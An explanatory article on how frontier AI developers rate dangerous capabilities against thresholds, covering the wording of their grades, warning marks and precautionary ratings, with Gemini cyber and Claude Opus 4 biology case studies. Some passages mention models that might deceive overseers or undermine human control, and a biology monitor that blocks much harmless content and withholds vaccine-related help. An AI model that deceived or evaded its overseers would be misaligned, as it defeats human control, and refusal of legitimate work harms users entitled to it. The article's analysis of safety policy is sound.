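# "Approaching" and "at threshold": how AI developers rate dangerous capabilities, and what evidence a rating needs

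## Capability thresholds and the ratings given against them

A frontier safety framework sets out how an AI developer will recognise that one of its models has become capable of something very dangerous, and what the developer will do then. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. Three of the largest developers have such frameworks: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), first published in September 2023; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), first published in December 2023; and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), first published in May 2024. The frameworks deal with rare and very large harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

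METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was the first to propose policies of this kind. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists their shared features, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for testing, and an intention to test models in a way that does not underestimate their capabilities. Anthropic still calls its policy voluntary, but California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now cover how developers document and manage the largest risks. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to meet both, while keeping its older framework as the foundation. The new framework's threshold for harm is far lower than the older one's, and includes a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident.

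### From a path to harm to a threshold

Developers set capability thresholds by reasoning backwards from the harm. Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then looks for the smallest set of capabilities the model would need to do so. That set is the threshold, which Google calls a Critical Capability Level. OpenAI has two levels in each domain, High and Critical. In these frameworks, a capability is something a model can do, or can help a person do, when someone makes a serious effort to draw it out.

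Biology is the standard example. Few of the people who might want to carry out an attack with a known pathogen have the laboratory skill to do it, and that shortage of skill protects everyone else. A model that can make up for the missing skill makes such an attack possible for more people. OpenAI therefore sets its High threshold at a model whose help enables a "novice", someone with a basic relevant technical background, to create a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's threshold covers a similar person, such as a science or engineering graduate, and includes help with deploying the weapon as well as making it. Google's refers to actors with low to medium resources and doesn't specify their education.

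Uplift is how much better a person does with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Measuring it requires a baseline, and developers have chosen different ones. OpenAI compares with the tools available in 2021. Google compares with a world without generative AI. Anthropic, in its threshold for novel weapons, gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. With a fixed baseline, a new model can count as giving uplift even if it adds nothing to what a rival's chatbot already offers. A moving baseline would be worse, because each release would be compared only with the one before it. Each improvement would look small, and models could eventually go well past the point of danger without any of them crossing a threshold.

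Developers do not set thresholds for every danger. OpenAI tracks a capability only if there is a plausible causal path to severe harm, tests can measure the capability, the outcome was not achievable with earlier tools, and the harm is immediate or irreversible. Based on these criteria, which draw partly on Meta's framework, it removed persuasion from its list in 2025. It also moved nuclear weapons to a lower category for further research, in part because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. Google has a threshold for harmful manipulation but labels it exploratory. If a developer gives no rating in a domain, readers can therefore infer that it has no threshold there, but very little about whether the model is safe in that respect.

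Some proposals would limit general capability instead of starting from a path to harm. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI suggested on 30 November that the whole industry agree on such limits, the first of which would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. One of the yardsticks it named is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The proposal is not binding. Perplexity would be much easier to measure than a model's help with a weapon, but much less informative about any particular harm.

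### Tests and the effort behind them

Whether testers find a capability in a model depends partly on how hard they try to draw it out. This effort, called elicitation, can involve better prompts, tools, more computation, or further training. OpenAI aims to match what a determined attacker could extract. It tests a variant of the model that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and in the best available scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. It still treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, since someone may later find a better method.

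Developers cannot test the harm itself, so they use proxy tests, in which they measure something easier or safer and treat the result as a sign. OpenAI's biology tests cover information needed at five stages of creating a threat, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work. Most of its proxy tests run automatically and have a score, set in advance, at which the model may have reached the threshold. If the results are too inconclusive, the company can order a "deep dive", such as a study in a real laboratory or an attempt by outside experts to misuse the model.

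Proxy tests are better at ruling out a capability than at confirming it. OpenAI accepts that failing some tests helps to show that a model has not reached a threshold, but that passing them does not show that it has. A model that cannot answer basic questions about a laboratory procedure will not guide a beginner through it, so its failure is rule-out evidence. A model that answers all of them has one ingredient of the capability but may lack others, such as noticing from a confused description what has gone wrong at the bench. Evidence of the whole capability, or rule-in evidence, is much harder to get, so the final rating is a judgement based on all the available evidence rather than on a score alone.

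### Capability, tendency, safeguards and risk

A rating matters because it triggers safeguards. Google divides these into security measures, which protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft or tampering, and deployment measures, which include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and checking who its users are. Safeguards take resources to run. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at roughly 20% of computation. If safeguards took no resources, developers could put the strongest ones on every model and would hardly need thresholds.

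A capability rating describes what a model can do, which is different from the risk it poses. Google separates the two by first assessing "inherent" risk, which is the risk without safeguards, and then "residual" risk, which is the risk that remains with them in place. A model that could coach a beginner through making a pathogen is at the threshold even if it refuses every such request and a monitor catches the few attempts to trick it. Its residual risk may be low. However, a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the monitor and remove the refusals with further training, so it would be a mistake to lower the capability rating because of the safeguards. Residual risk also depends on factors outside the model. Google considers how widely it will release the model, how often people have attempted this sort of misuse, and whether other companies' models already offer the same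 capability with weaker protection.

How much a model's tendencies, or propensities, matter depends on the risk. In misuse, a human supplies the bad intention, so the model's lack of one offers little reassurance. Propensities matter much more when the worry is that the model itself may act against its developer's wishes, because a model that could deceive its overseers but almost never does is less dangerous than one that tries. Google can accept a model that has reached its level for stealth if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it materially dangerous.

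The frameworks mix capability with use and effects. Google's threshold for accelerating AI research requires that a model "has been used" to speed up progress, which concerns its use and effects. Anthropic labels the relevant column of its table "Capability or usage threshold". Its threshold for misaligned systems (systems that might pursue aims their developer did not intend) depends in part on how heavily people rely on the systems and how much sensitive access the systems have. The same model could therefore reach that threshold in one company but not in another.

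### Why two answers are not enough

A capability threshold is either reached or not, but the capability itself grows gradually, and developers measure it only at intervals and with imperfect tests.

Suppose a developer scores an ability from 0 to 100 and sets the threshold at 70. Tests are off by up to 5 points in either direction, and models gain about 10 points between rounds of testing. A model that scores 62 is *approaching* the threshold, because its true level is at most 67 but its successor will probably pass 70 before the next round. A model that scores 67 could have a true level anywhere from 62 to 72, so its developer *cannot rule out* that it has reached the threshold, and the cautious course is to treat it as if it had. A model that scores 80 is *at threshold*, because its true level is at least 75.

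"Approaching" is a claim about a model's distance from the threshold and the speed of progress toward it, while "cannot rule out" describes the state of the evidence. A more precise test could place the model at 67 below the threshold or above it without any change in the model. Something similar happened with Astra, a model that OpenAI had not yet released. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattack. After gathering more evidence and running more tests, it declared in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the threshold.

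Real thresholds are written as sentences, not as points on a scale from 0 to 100, and whether a model meets one depends on how people interpret words like "meaningful", "significantly" and "substantially". Two experts can agree on every test result and still disagree on whether the help a model gives is meaningful, and more testing does not resolve that kind of disagreement.

The other reason for intermediate ratings is that safeguards take months to build and test. A developer that waits for a firm "reached" rating may have a finished model and no safeguards for it. OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding.

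### The grades in current use

Google's framework is version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, and Anthropic's is version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026. OpenAI's is version 2, from April 2025. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it, but the posts from 7 October to 9 November on the company's *Safety* news page include no new version. Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, published a framework with three coloured zones in July 2025. The rows for Meta and the Shanghai laboratory give the grades from these first editions.

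| Developer | Its own word | Plain meaning | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Alert threshold | The model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment | Assess how near the model is and draw up a response plan; reset the mark if the model is still far off and the risk acceptable |
| | Tracked Capability Level | Without safeguards, a heightened risk of significant but not severe harm; exists for weapons of mass destruction and for stealth | Bring the residual risk down to an acceptable level before external release, and for stealth also before high-risk internal use |
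| | Critical Capability Level | Without safeguards, a heightened risk of severe harm | As above, with a safety case in addition; protect the weights at the recommended level or justify another; for AI research, cover high-risk internal use too |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | High | The model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm | Have security controls during development and sufficient safeguards before release |
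| | Critical | The model creates a meaningful risk of a new route to severe harm, without precedent | Have safeguards during development too; halt further development until the company has specified what they must be |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Tiers 1, 2 and 3 | In biology and cyberattack, Tier 1 is limited help; Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow High and Critical | Release only if the residual risk is acceptable |
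| Anthropic | A threshold, with no grades of nearness | The model has the capability, or the role, that the threshold describes | Carry out the company's own plan for that threshold; stricter recommendations for the whole industry do not bind it alone |
| Meta | Moderate | No significant uplift towards a catastrophic scenario | Release, with safeguards as appropriate |
| | High | Significant uplift, but not enough to carry the scenario out | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate |
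| | Critical | The model would uniquely enable the scenario, and safeguards cannot contain the risk | Stop development |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Green zone | Manageable risk | Deploy as normal and keep monitoring |
| | Yellow zone | The model has crossed an early-warning line | Strengthen safeguards and control deployment |
| | Red zone | The model has crossed a line that the laboratory treats as intolerable | Suspend development, deployment or both |

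The safety case in Google's row is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power also use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for this kind of documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues, and concedes that it is difficult to make it as rigorous for AI as it is in those industries.

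Companies define "critical" differently. Google uses it for its main level for severe harm and allows development to continue above it. OpenAI uses it for the upper of two levels, where the default is to halt development. Google's cyber threshold, which requires enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add to expected harm at a severe scale, is closer to OpenAI's High than to its Critical. Unlike both companies' levels, Meta's grades already take safeguards into account, so a dangerous capability with sound protection can be rated moderate. A reader who sees "critical" in one company's announcement and "high" in another's cannot tell from those words which model is more capable.

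Of these developers, only Google and the Shanghai laboratory have a formal grade for models near a threshold. Google has alert thresholds, and the laboratory has a yellow line. OpenAI uses "approaching" only as a description. In June 2025, it described the steps it was taking as its models approached the High threshold for biology, but it had no grade to assign them. It had just removed "low" and "medium" from its framework because, it said, they played no part in its operations. OpenAI does require additional safeguards during development for a model it forecasts will reach Critical, though no fixed criterion determines when it must make such a forecast. Anthropic has no warning grade, but it says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research might be sensible.

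Lower levels such as Google's Tracked Capability Levels and OpenAI's High describe dangers in their own right and have their own safeguards. A model may stay at one of them for years without getting close to the level above. An alert threshold, by contrast, describes no harm, and its only purpose is to give early warning of the next level.

The table has no row for "cannot rule out". In practice, OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were, even without direct evidence. Google has written the phrase into a definition. A model reaches its level for stealth and situational awareness when Google "cannot rule out" that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control, so doubt is enough to put a model at that threshold. In the first tests it published under its framework, in July 2025, the Shanghai laboratory placed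 no model in the red zone, but for biological and chemical risks it could not rule out that most of the models it had tested were already in the yellow zone.

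## "Approaching": a warning mark set below the threshold

A model is *approaching* a capability threshold when its developer still judges it to be below the threshold, but it has passed a warning mark set lower down or will probably reach the threshold soon. The model may be near in capability, meaning it already does most of what the threshold describes. It may also be near in time, meaning it or its next version may reach the threshold before anyone tests again.

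A model that is near a threshold in capability is often near it in time too, but not always. For example, if a model can carry out every stage of a cyberattack except one, and nobody knows how to train the missing skill, it is near the threshold in capability but may stay below it for years. A second model that fails at half of the stages is much further away in capability, but it may well reach the threshold first if its predecessor failed at nearly all of them six months earlier. Nearness in time matters more for planning, because a developer needs time to build safeguards.

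Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines its alert threshold by time alone, as a flag that a model may reach the capability level before the next assessment. The definition sets no minimum level of skill, so a model can meet an alert threshold and still lack much of the capability. It also makes the rating depend on the testing schedule. A developer that tests once a year may have to describe a model as "approaching" when a developer that tests monthly would not, even if the model and its scores are the same.

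### Where the mark has to lie

The position of a warning mark follows from the worst case it has to cover, which is a model that scores just under the mark today. Nobody raises an alarm. The test may have understated the model, so its true level could already be somewhat higher than its score. Development then goes on until the next test, which does raise the alarm, and continues while the developer builds safeguards. For the warning to have been early enough, the model must still be below the threshold on the day the safeguards are ready. Working backwards from that day gives:

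warning mark = threshold − monthly progress × (months to the next test + months to build safeguards) − measurement error

Everything after the first minus sign is the safety margin. Google calls the part that covers progress between tests a "safety buffer", and uses "safety margin" for the part that allows for uncertainty when deciding whether a model may already have reached a level.

Take an invented scale on which the threshold is 80 points, models gain 3 points a month, the next test is four months away, safeguards take two months to build, and tests are off by up to 5 points. The mark is then 80 − 18 − 5 = 57. A model that scores 56 might really be at 61. Four months later it is at 73 and the test catches it, and two months after that it is at 79, with the safeguards finished and one point to spare. The mark moves when the assumptions change:

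| Case | Progress per month | Months to next test | Months to build safeguards | Error | Warning mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 57 |
| Progress doubles | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 39 |
| Progress doubles, monthly tests | 6 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 57 |
| Safeguards already built | 3 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 63 |
| Progress roughly quadruples | 12.5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

When progress doubles, a model at 40 points is already past the mark, with only half the points the threshold requires. Fast progress can therefore make a model "approaching" in one sense but not the other. In the last row, every model is past the mark, even one that can do nothing at all, so the warning no longer distinguishes between models. The developer can move the mark somewhat closer to the threshold by testing more often or by building the safeguards before it needs them.

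Progress rarely comes in equal monthly steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. On a measure that doubles at that rate, scores grow by a factor of about 1.7 in six months, so a warning mark meant to give six months' notice would have to be set at about 60% of the threshold, before any allowance for error. If the doubling time fell to four months, the mark would have to be set at about 35%. A developer that extrapolates in a straight line from last year's gains will set its mark too high.

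Google quantified the buffer in the first version of its framework, from May 2024. It aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in "effective compute" and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Effective compute is a single measure that combines a model's size, its data, the computation spent on it and improvements in algorithms. A sixfold increase corresponds very roughly to a model two to two and a half times as large. Google intended to design tests that it was confident a model would pass before coming within one such interval of the threshold.

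This buffer is exactly one testing interval wide. It covers progress until the next test, but measurement error is covered only by the word "confident", and there is no separate allowance for the time it takes to build safeguards. If a model reached the mark before its safeguards were ready, Google would instead put further development or deployment on hold, or take additional steps such as running more precise tests. In the formula, a hold on development sets monthly progress to zero while the safeguards catch up, so a developer that is really prepared to stop can use a narrower buffer.

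Under Version 3.1, from April 2026, Google instead carries out a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. It repeats the assessment for a later version of the model only if that version has materially improved and the improvement could undermine the case for treating its risks as acceptable. Between full assessments, it may run lighter tests to confirm that a model is still below the levels. Google says it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds, the two remedies in the table, if progress makes the buffer inadequate. The passage on alert thresholds does not specify the buffer's width in compute or months, though the interval it has to cover can be a whole generation of models.

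Test results can change completely from one model generation to the next. AISI worked with the security company SpecterOps to build Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, while its newer GPT-6 Astra took control of the target systems in every run it completed. A developer using success on this range as its warning mark would have had no warning from the older model's results. The exercise had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services more directly than AISI had intended. These flaws weaken conclusions about real networks more than they weaken the comparison between the models.

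A useful warning therefore needs a test on which models can make partial progress. The test could include tasks of graded difficulty, or record how many stages a model completes before it gets stuck. Time and cost can also show improvement after success rates stop rising. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy as reliably as GPT-6 Astra, but its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

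A model can also become more capable after release, even if its weights stay the same. AISI pointed out that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human steering the model could all improve on the results it had measured. In 2024, Google partly allowed for this by including in a model's capabilities whatever foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding could add. The margin also has to cover any such improvements that testers fail to anticipate.

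### Lower thresholds for lesser harm

Google's Tracked Capability Levels, introduced in version 3.1, also lie below its Critical Capability Levels, but they mark capabilities that could cause less serious harm, not how close a model is to a critical level. An alert threshold should move down when progress speeds up or tests become less frequent, whereas a Tracked Capability Level should change only if Google revises its view of which capabilities can cause significant harm. If progress were very fast, the alert threshold for severe harm might even lie below the tracked level, because a model could pass both the tracked and critical levels before the next assessment.

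Google also uses its early warning tests to assess how close a model is to a tracked level. So far it has tracked levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for stealth and situational awareness (a model's ability to act unnoticed and to understand its own circumstances). It has none for cyberattack, though it may add more levels. Google's cyber ratings therefore concern only the distance to severe harm, which makes them the simplest example of how the company uses its warning mark.

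### Google's cyber ratings from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon

Google wanted to connect the wording of its cyber threshold, Cyber Uplift Level 1, to something measurable, so it studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, data theft, state espionage and computer worms. It split each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions. Internal and outside specialists can disagree about harm on a severe scale, but they can more easily estimate what a phase costs. Google asked one or two experts on each case for that estimate, and also estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate. Its tests are meant to show how much money a model would save an attacker on average.

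Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think were the first models to reach the alert threshold on this scale. Google looked more closely and concluded that neither had reached the threshold itself.

Gemini 3 Pro followed in November 2025. It solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of Google's test, which were at the level of an experienced cybersecurity professional, but it solved none of the 13 in the second version from end to end. Google rated it as past the alert threshold in cybersecurity and below the Critical Capability Level. The same assessment includes an example of a clearly-below rating. In AI research, Gemini 3 Pro did better than its predecessors, but its overall score was still substantially below the alert threshold.

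The cyber results suggest that Gemini 3 Pro could not reliably carry out whole attacks of the kind in the second test, but they are much weaker evidence of how far it was from doing so. The first test had become too easy to measure further progress, since only one challenge remained unsolved. On the second, a model scored zero whether it failed at the first step or the last. Without a count of the steps completed by successive models, nobody could estimate from these two scores how soon a model would start to succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored zero on Zero Energy, and one generation later every completed run succeeded.

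The 13 failures are also limited as evidence because the threshold concerns uplift, and a skilled person may be able to supply the step that the model could not. A model that did nine tenths of the work might greatly cut the cost of an attack without ever finishing one alone. Failing to complete an attack end to end is therefore strong evidence that a model is below a threshold for autonomous attacks, but weaker evidence that it is below one for uplift. Google's estimates of cost by phase address this problem in principle, because they can count partial help.

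Gemini 3.1 Pro received the same rating in February 2026. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, reports that the model was more capable in cyber than Gemini 3 Pro and had reached the alert threshold, but still fell short of the uplift required for the Critical Capability Level. The rating stayed the same because Google has only one grade for everything between the alert threshold and the Critical Capability Level.

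Google changed its wording for Gemini 4 Argon. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers the model's cyber capability under separate headings for threat models, assessment against the threshold, elicitation and independent testing. The central finding, from the executive summary as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, is that Google "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" Cyber Uplift Level 1, where "unmitigated" means without safeguards. Google applied the same phrase to its threshold for biological information and to its tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, and described the model as a significant step up from earlier Gemini models in these domains.

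The phrase joins two ratings that Google had kept apart. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google reserved a designation for cases where it could not rule out a model "being at" a Critical Capability Level, and committed to applying safeguards in those cases. Taken literally, its finding on Argon is weaker, because Google doubts only whether the model is near the level. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had already passed the alert threshold in 2025 and Argon is far more capable, so Google had little reason to doubt that Argon was at least approaching the level. The summary makes more sense if Google meant that Argon might have reached it. Mowshowitz also says the assessment could not rule out various thresholds, and he found the accompanying table of ratings sloppy and confusing.

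The choice of reading matters because a model that is only approaching the threshold needs a response plan, while one that may have reached it needs the same safeguards as one that has. The phrase does not support a positive finding that Argon is at the threshold.

Public test results don't settle the matter. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports Google's claim that Argon can find, confirm and patch critical vulnerabilities without human help. The model scored 68% on a test of fixing security flaws. Google's security subsidiary Wiz ran a test in which models probe live web systems without seeing their source code. Argon beat the specialised Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber there at finding vulnerabilities and producing evidence that an attack would work. These abilities are useful in an attack, but none of the scores measures how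 much a particular attacker would save.

Four weeks after that report on Argon, Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reported Google's claim that Argon's successor, Carbon, is better than earlier models at finding flaws and at judging whether attackers could exploit them. Google would at first give access only to some cyber defenders. As of 23 November, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* listed no card for Carbon. This doesn't show that Google skipped an assessment, since it may assess a model without publishing a card. Version 3.1 also lets it forgo a full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers. But if stronger models come out a month apart, an alert threshold can give a developer many months of notice only if it is set several models' worth of progress below the capability threshold.

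### Whether a model can approach for ever

An "approaching" rating does not expire, so critics can object that it lets a developer put off its heavier duties indefinitely. Three successive Pro models, Gemini 2.5, 3 and 3.1, held the same cyber rating. Under version 3.1 of its framework, Google considers a model's risk acceptable for further development and release if the model has reached no tracked or critical level, even if it has passed an alert threshold. Passing an alert threshold triggers a response plan, but that plan may consist of moving the threshold if the model is still far from the capability level and its risks are acceptable.

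A developer can have honest reasons to move the warning mark. Its first attempt may be much too low, and a mark that every model passes is useless. It can also have honest reasons to replace an easy test with a harder one, since passing the easy test never proved that a model had the whole capability. But outsiders who see the mark rise, or a new test appear once a model has mastered the old one, cannot tell better calibration from avoidance unless the developer committed beforehand to a result that would count as reaching the threshold. Mowshowitz has a similar complaint about the whole industry, that "no one is willing to commit to anything," though he accepts that holistic judgements can work in a company with a strong safety culture and considers the practical decisions of the three major developers reasonable so far.

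In Google's defense, it had already applied safeguards at the alert stage. With Gemini 3 Pro, Google continued its cyber mitigations as a precaution and judged that they substantially reduced the risk. It went further with Argon, which it released in phases. Trusted defenders and Google's own teams could use a version without cyber guardrails. Google strengthened the safeguards for everyone else and used monitors that watched the model's reasoning and actions and stopped it when necessary. If the protections are much the same on either side of the threshold, a late finding that a model has crossed it does less damage. Safeguards that already exist also remove from the formula the months needed to build them.

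This is a good answer to the charge that the rating left users' access unprotected, but a weaker one to the charge of postponement. Google described the safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as precautionary, so the company could have withdrawn them without changing the rating. The safety case and the recommended level of protection against theft of the weights become requirements only at the Critical Capability Level. The framework has also become less definite about what Google would do if a model passed the mark before its safeguards were ready. In 2024, Google wrote that it would put work on hold or take extra steps, whereas the corresponding passage in version 3.1 does not specify what the response plan would contain.

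A developer could answer most of the objection without lowering its threshold. Before testing the next model, it could announce how many of the 13 end-to-end challenges the model must solve to receive a stricter rating than "approaching". It could also set a date by which it must either produce new evidence that the model is below the threshold or treat the model as having reached it. Either rule would leave room for expert judgement, but the developer would have to explain any departure from the rule publicly.

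Critics of OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, made the opposite complaint, that it had no safety margin below its thresholds. Version 2, from 2025, still largely lacks one. OpenAI sets scores in advance for its automated tests, and a model that meets them may already have reached a threshold. These scores can allow for measurement error but include no fixed allowance for progress before the next test. Instead of a margin, OpenAI relies on forecasts that a model will cross a threshold.

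A good forecast can give the same warning as a mark set below the threshold, but only if someone decides to make one. If the developer has fixed a mark in advance, reaching it triggers the warning automatically. OpenAI found that Astra had reached Critical only 25 days after its "cannot rule out" announcement. Work on safeguards that take months to build has to begin well before such an announcement.

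## "Cannot rule out": acting as if the threshold were reached

A developer that rates a model as *approaching* a threshold claims to know that the model is still below it. A developer that *cannot rule out* the threshold no longer has the rule-out evidence for that claim, but it also lacks the rule-in evidence to show that the model has reached the threshold.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 divides the company's tests into rule-out tests, which can show that a model is below the threshold, and rule-in tests, which can show that it has reached it. Most are rule-out tests. Rule-in tests are much harder to run because they demand consistent success and typically involve a trial with people. A model can therefore pass most of the rule-out tests before anyone has completed a rule-in test, and in the meantime its developer cannot say whether the model has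 reached the threshold.

Further analysis sometimes resolves a "cannot rule out" rating. Google at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and later concluded that it had not. Weak testing can also produce the rating, since a developer that ran no tests could not rule out any capability. No test excludes a capability with complete certainty, so "cannot rule out" means little until someone decides how much doubt justifies the rating.

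### The argument for precaution

A developer has to choose safeguards before it knows whether the model has the capability, and it can make two mistakes. If it leaves the safeguards off and the capability is real, the mistake costs H. If it applies them and the capability is not real, the mistake costs C. Let p be the probability that the model has reached the threshold. Leaving the safeguards off then costs p × H on average, and applying them costs (1 − p) × C. Applying them is the better choice when p × H is larger than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as

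p > C / (C + H)

If H is 99 times C, the cut-off is 1/100, or 1%. A developer that is 98% sure its model is below the threshold should still act as if the model had reached it, because the remaining 2% chance is above the cut-off. Developers can also use the formula to define "ruled out" as p being below the cut-off.

H is not the damage done by a successful attack. It is the harm to be expected from leaving a capable model unprotected, so the damage has to be multiplied by the chance that someone actually uses the model to cause it. Suppose that an attack would do $200 billion of damage and that needless safeguards cost $20 million. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on that chance:

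| Chance that someone uses the unprotected model for the attack | H | Apply the safeguards if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2 billion | 1% |
| 0.1% | $200 million | 9% |
| 0.01% | $20 million | 50% |

The argument also assumes that the safeguards work. If they would prevent only half the expected harm, only that half counts towards H, and a 1% cut-off rises to about 2%.

### Whether anyone can estimate the costs, and who pays them

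Nobody has good figures for H. Google estimates the harm in its CBRN scenarios from published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own judgement, but calls the results "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data. It uses them mainly to rank scenarios and gauge the size of the harm. Anthropic is unsure how uplift in a test translates into the real world. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave a value for p when explaining the ratings of Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, so the formula is more useful for checking their reasoning than for describing how they decided.

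Rough estimates are enough when H is far larger than C. If H is between 100 and 10,000 times C, the cut-off is between about 1% and 0.01%, and a developer who sees a 10% chance that the threshold has been reached should act in either case. When H and C are closer, the answer depends on numbers that nobody has. The argument is therefore strong for a filter on dangerous biology questions and weaker for a halt to development, which is OpenAI's default at its Critical level. C is so much larger for a halt that the same 10% chance might not justify one, unless H is larger too.

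Part of C falls on the developer, for example as extra computation, and the rest falls on legitimate users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a monitor that reads biology conversations and blocks dangerous answers. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, it caught 84% of the content it should have caught, but about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. The error rate in ordinary traffic may be quite different. OpenAI accepted these false alarms because it preferred blocking some safe uses to missing dangerous ones. The model also withholds detailed help with some biology that has both good and bad uses, including work towards vaccines and drugs, so part of C is slower medical research. Both companies try to reduce this part of C by giving vetted organisations fuller access.

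Most of H falls on the public. If a developer counts only its own losses, and those are a hundredth of H, its cut-off rises from 1% to about 50%. A decision that is rational for the developer could therefore take far too much risk with other people's lives. This is a good reason to settle the burden of proof in advance, as Anthropic did in the policy it had in force in 2025. The policy required stricter safeguards if a model reached a threshold. Anthropic explained that it also required them if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

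H also depends on what other companies do, because an attacker who can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model gains little from a second source. OpenAI's framework allows for this. If the company confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may relax its own, as long as doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

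### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. It had to decide whether either model could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and deploy CBRN weapons. A model with that capability needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Anthropic had released every earlier model with the weaker ASL-2 safeguards. Its own tests covered only biology, and it relied on government partners for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

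In one trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% for the control group, 42% for the group with Sonnet 4 and 63% for the group with Opus 4, which Anthropic reported as uplifts of 1.70 and 2.53 times. Anthropic had judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times would add significant risk.

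Opus 4 was on the acceptable side of the lower mark, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out the threshold, which was sensible with groups this small. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same score for Opus 4 would have meant an uplift of about 2.9. Sonnet 4 would have reached 2.8 only if the control average had fallen to 15%.

The trial was much less suited to showing that a model *had* reached the threshold. The control group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans would have given only a fourfold uplift, which is below the upper mark. Anthropic also gave an alternative mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If this refers to the difference between the groups' average scores, the trial could not have reached it either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

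In a second set of tests, models worked through two long virology tasks that combined biological design with laboratory protocols. A score below 50% would rule the capability out, a score above 80% would count towards ruling it in, and anything between called for more evaluation. With five attempts at each task, Opus 4 scored 83% on the first and 72% on the second. The first score was above the 80% mark, but Anthropic still did not conclude that the model had reached the threshold. Most of the improvement over the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, came from the design part of the tasks.

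Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned the models over three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process of acquiring a weapon, but still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several of Anthropic's outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

Other results were more reassuring. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well below the target of 27 and one fewer than Sonnet 3.7. In a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders, no model could produce a design that both worked and escaped detection. Neither result settled the matter, although Anthropic defines a rule-out test as one where missing the target shows that the capability is absent. Anthropic considered the 33 questions unreliable because human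 graders varied too much. More generally, a test can rule out a capability only if nobody could cause the harm without the skill it measures, and biology tests seldom meet that condition for every route to a weapon.

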